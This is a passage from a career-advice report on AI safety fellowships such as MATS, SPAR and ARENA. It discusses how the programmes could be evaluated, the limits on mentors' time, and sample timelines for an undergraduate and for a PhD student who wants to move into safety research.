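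MATS could measure its effect with the rankings it already collects. For each mentor, it could compare the lowest-ranked applicant who got a place with the highest-ranked one who didn't. The two should be similar, and the 100 mentors in the summer 2026 round would provide up to 100 pairs. Suppose 70 of the accepted applicants and 55 of the rejected ones work in AI safety two years later. The difference of 15 points, with a standard error of about 7, would be a much better estimate of the programme's effect than 75 percent.

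Rejected applicants who reapply would complicate the comparison, since MATS routinely accepts people after several attempts. Removing them from the rejected group would leave a higher share of people who had given up, making the fellowship look better than it is. MATS should therefore group everyone by the result of their first application. It should also look up the careers of people who don't reply to its survey, so that the results don't depend on who responds.

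### Short projects and busy mentors

Employers have good reason to doubt that a three-month fellowship is enough to show that someone can work independently. A fellow may spend the first month finding a question with her mentor's help, and the mentor may also fix the experiment when it fails. The final poster won't show how much of the thinking was hers.

The extension addresses much of this criticism, because MATS then expects fellows to work with high autonomy for up to a year. But a student who must return to university in September may be unable to take it. Her thesis can serve the same purpose, particularly if she continues the same project and her mentor agrees to keep reading drafts. The thesis would show that she can work alone for a long time, and the mentor could vouch for her to employers who have never heard of her professor.

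Mentors' time is a harder problem. MATS had 100 mentors for 120 fellows in summer 2026, but in the 2024 survey, the mentors who helped least were generally those with little time or experience. SPAR spreads its mentors more thinly, with 309 participants on 80 projects in autumn 2025, or about four per project. Gleave's minimum of an hour with a mentor every other week would take two hours a week for a team of four, if the mentor met each person separately. Mentoring also takes up the time of senior researchers, whom employers say they lack.

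Fellows also learn from each other. In the 2024 survey, 82 percent said their peers were the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, compared with 72 percent for mentorship. Peers can find a bug or suggest a missing comparison, but a hiring manager won't trust a reference from them.

The best reason to do a fellowship is the mentor's reference, since few professors outside the field can write a comparable one. This reason is much stronger if the mentor has watched the fellow work every week than if they have met only three times. Before accepting a place, a student should ask how often the mentor met the previous fellows and what those fellows are doing now.

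MATS asks applicants for two referees, which favors students who already have good contacts. SPAR is a sensible place to get a first reference, since many of its mentors accept people with no research record.

### A plan for a third-year undergraduate

Suppose it is December 2026, and a student in the third year of a four-year American computer science degree wants to become a research engineer. She will graduate in May 2028. She has good marks in machine learning but has never worked on safety or on software that other people use. MATS has announced its summer 2027 dates. The other dates below assume SPAR, ARENA and MATS keep to their recent timetables, so she would need to check each one.

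| Date | What she does | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 17 December 2026 to mid-January 2027 | Applies to six or more SPAR projects and to MATS for the summer; takes BlueDot's six-day course before term starts | Knowledge of safety problems |
| Mid-February to mid-May 2027 | Spends ten hours a week on a SPAR project, about 130 hours in all | Fast experimentation; a first reference |
| Late February to early March 2027 | Applies to ARENA for the summer | A second chance of a place |
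| June to August 2027 | Takes a software internship, unless MATS accepts her | Work in a large codebase |
| September to December 2027 | Writes her final-year project on a question from the SPAR work; fixes bugs in an open-source tool for testing models | A longer piece of research; code that others have reviewed |
| December 2027 to January 2028 | Applies for jobs and for MATS's summer 2028 round | A choice between the two |

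She should apply for internships at once, because many large companies fill theirs early. If ARENA accepts her, she could attend until late June and ask an employer for a July start. If she gets neither, she can work through the ARENA curriculum at home in about ten weeks and spend the rest of the summer on the open-source tool.

SPAR may also turn her down, as it did two-thirds of those who applied to six to ten projects in autumn 2025. She could then join a reading group in February and use the remaining hours to replicate a safety paper. She would not get the reference, so she should ask a professor to supervise the replication and apply to SPAR again in the autumn.

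By January 2028 she would have one research project, one professional codebase and at least two people who knew her work well. That should be enough to apply for engineering jobs without waiting for MATS. If a good team offers her a job, she should normally take it.

### A plan for a PhD student whose supervisor doesn't work on safety

Suppose a student began a four-year British PhD in September 2026 with a supervisor who tests whether medical-image models still work at new hospitals. The student wants to work on deception in language models, but nobody in her research group does.

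In December 2026 she writes a one-page proposal for a single thesis chapter. The chapter would apply the group's methods to a different problem, testing whether a detector of false reports built for one language model still works on another. Her supervisor can judge most of the statistics and is more likely to agree to a chapter than to a new thesis. She also asks to spend eight hours a week on an outside project from February.

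She could also apply to MATS for summer 2027, since a rejection wouldn't count against her next time. But eleven weeks away in her first year might annoy a supervisor who has seen no benefit yet. One MATS alumnus said leaving to do unrelated work had slightly damaged their relationship with their PhD supervisor. She therefore puts off MATS for a year and applies to SPAR instead, choosing projects on detection or robustness.

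If SPAR accepts her, she works on the project from mid-February to mid-May 2027 and spends the summer turning it into a short workshop paper. Before her progress review in September, she asks the SPAR mentor or a safety researcher at another university to become her second supervisor. If SPAR rejects her, she runs a small version of the detector experiment herself and emails a graph of the results and a specific question to two or three researchers, who are more likely to reply to that than to a request for mentoring.

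In autumn 2027 she asks her university whether her stipend would stop during a fellowship and, if she is from abroad, whether her visa allows one. She gets her supervisor's agreement in writing, then applies to MATS in December for the summer of 2028. The evaluation programme would be a good alternative if it runs again, because she could do most of it without leaving.

After a summer at MATS, she would have to decide in September 2028 how to use the last two years of her funding. One alumnus returned to a PhD at Imperial and tried to turn an idea from MATS into a thesis project, while another paused a PhD to join Anthropic. She should return to her PhD if her supervisor will accept the new work as part of the thesis, and ask for a leave of absence if MATS offers an extension on a project that can't move to the university. If MATS never accepts her, she can still finish the chapter with her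 second supervisor and use it to apply for safety jobs.
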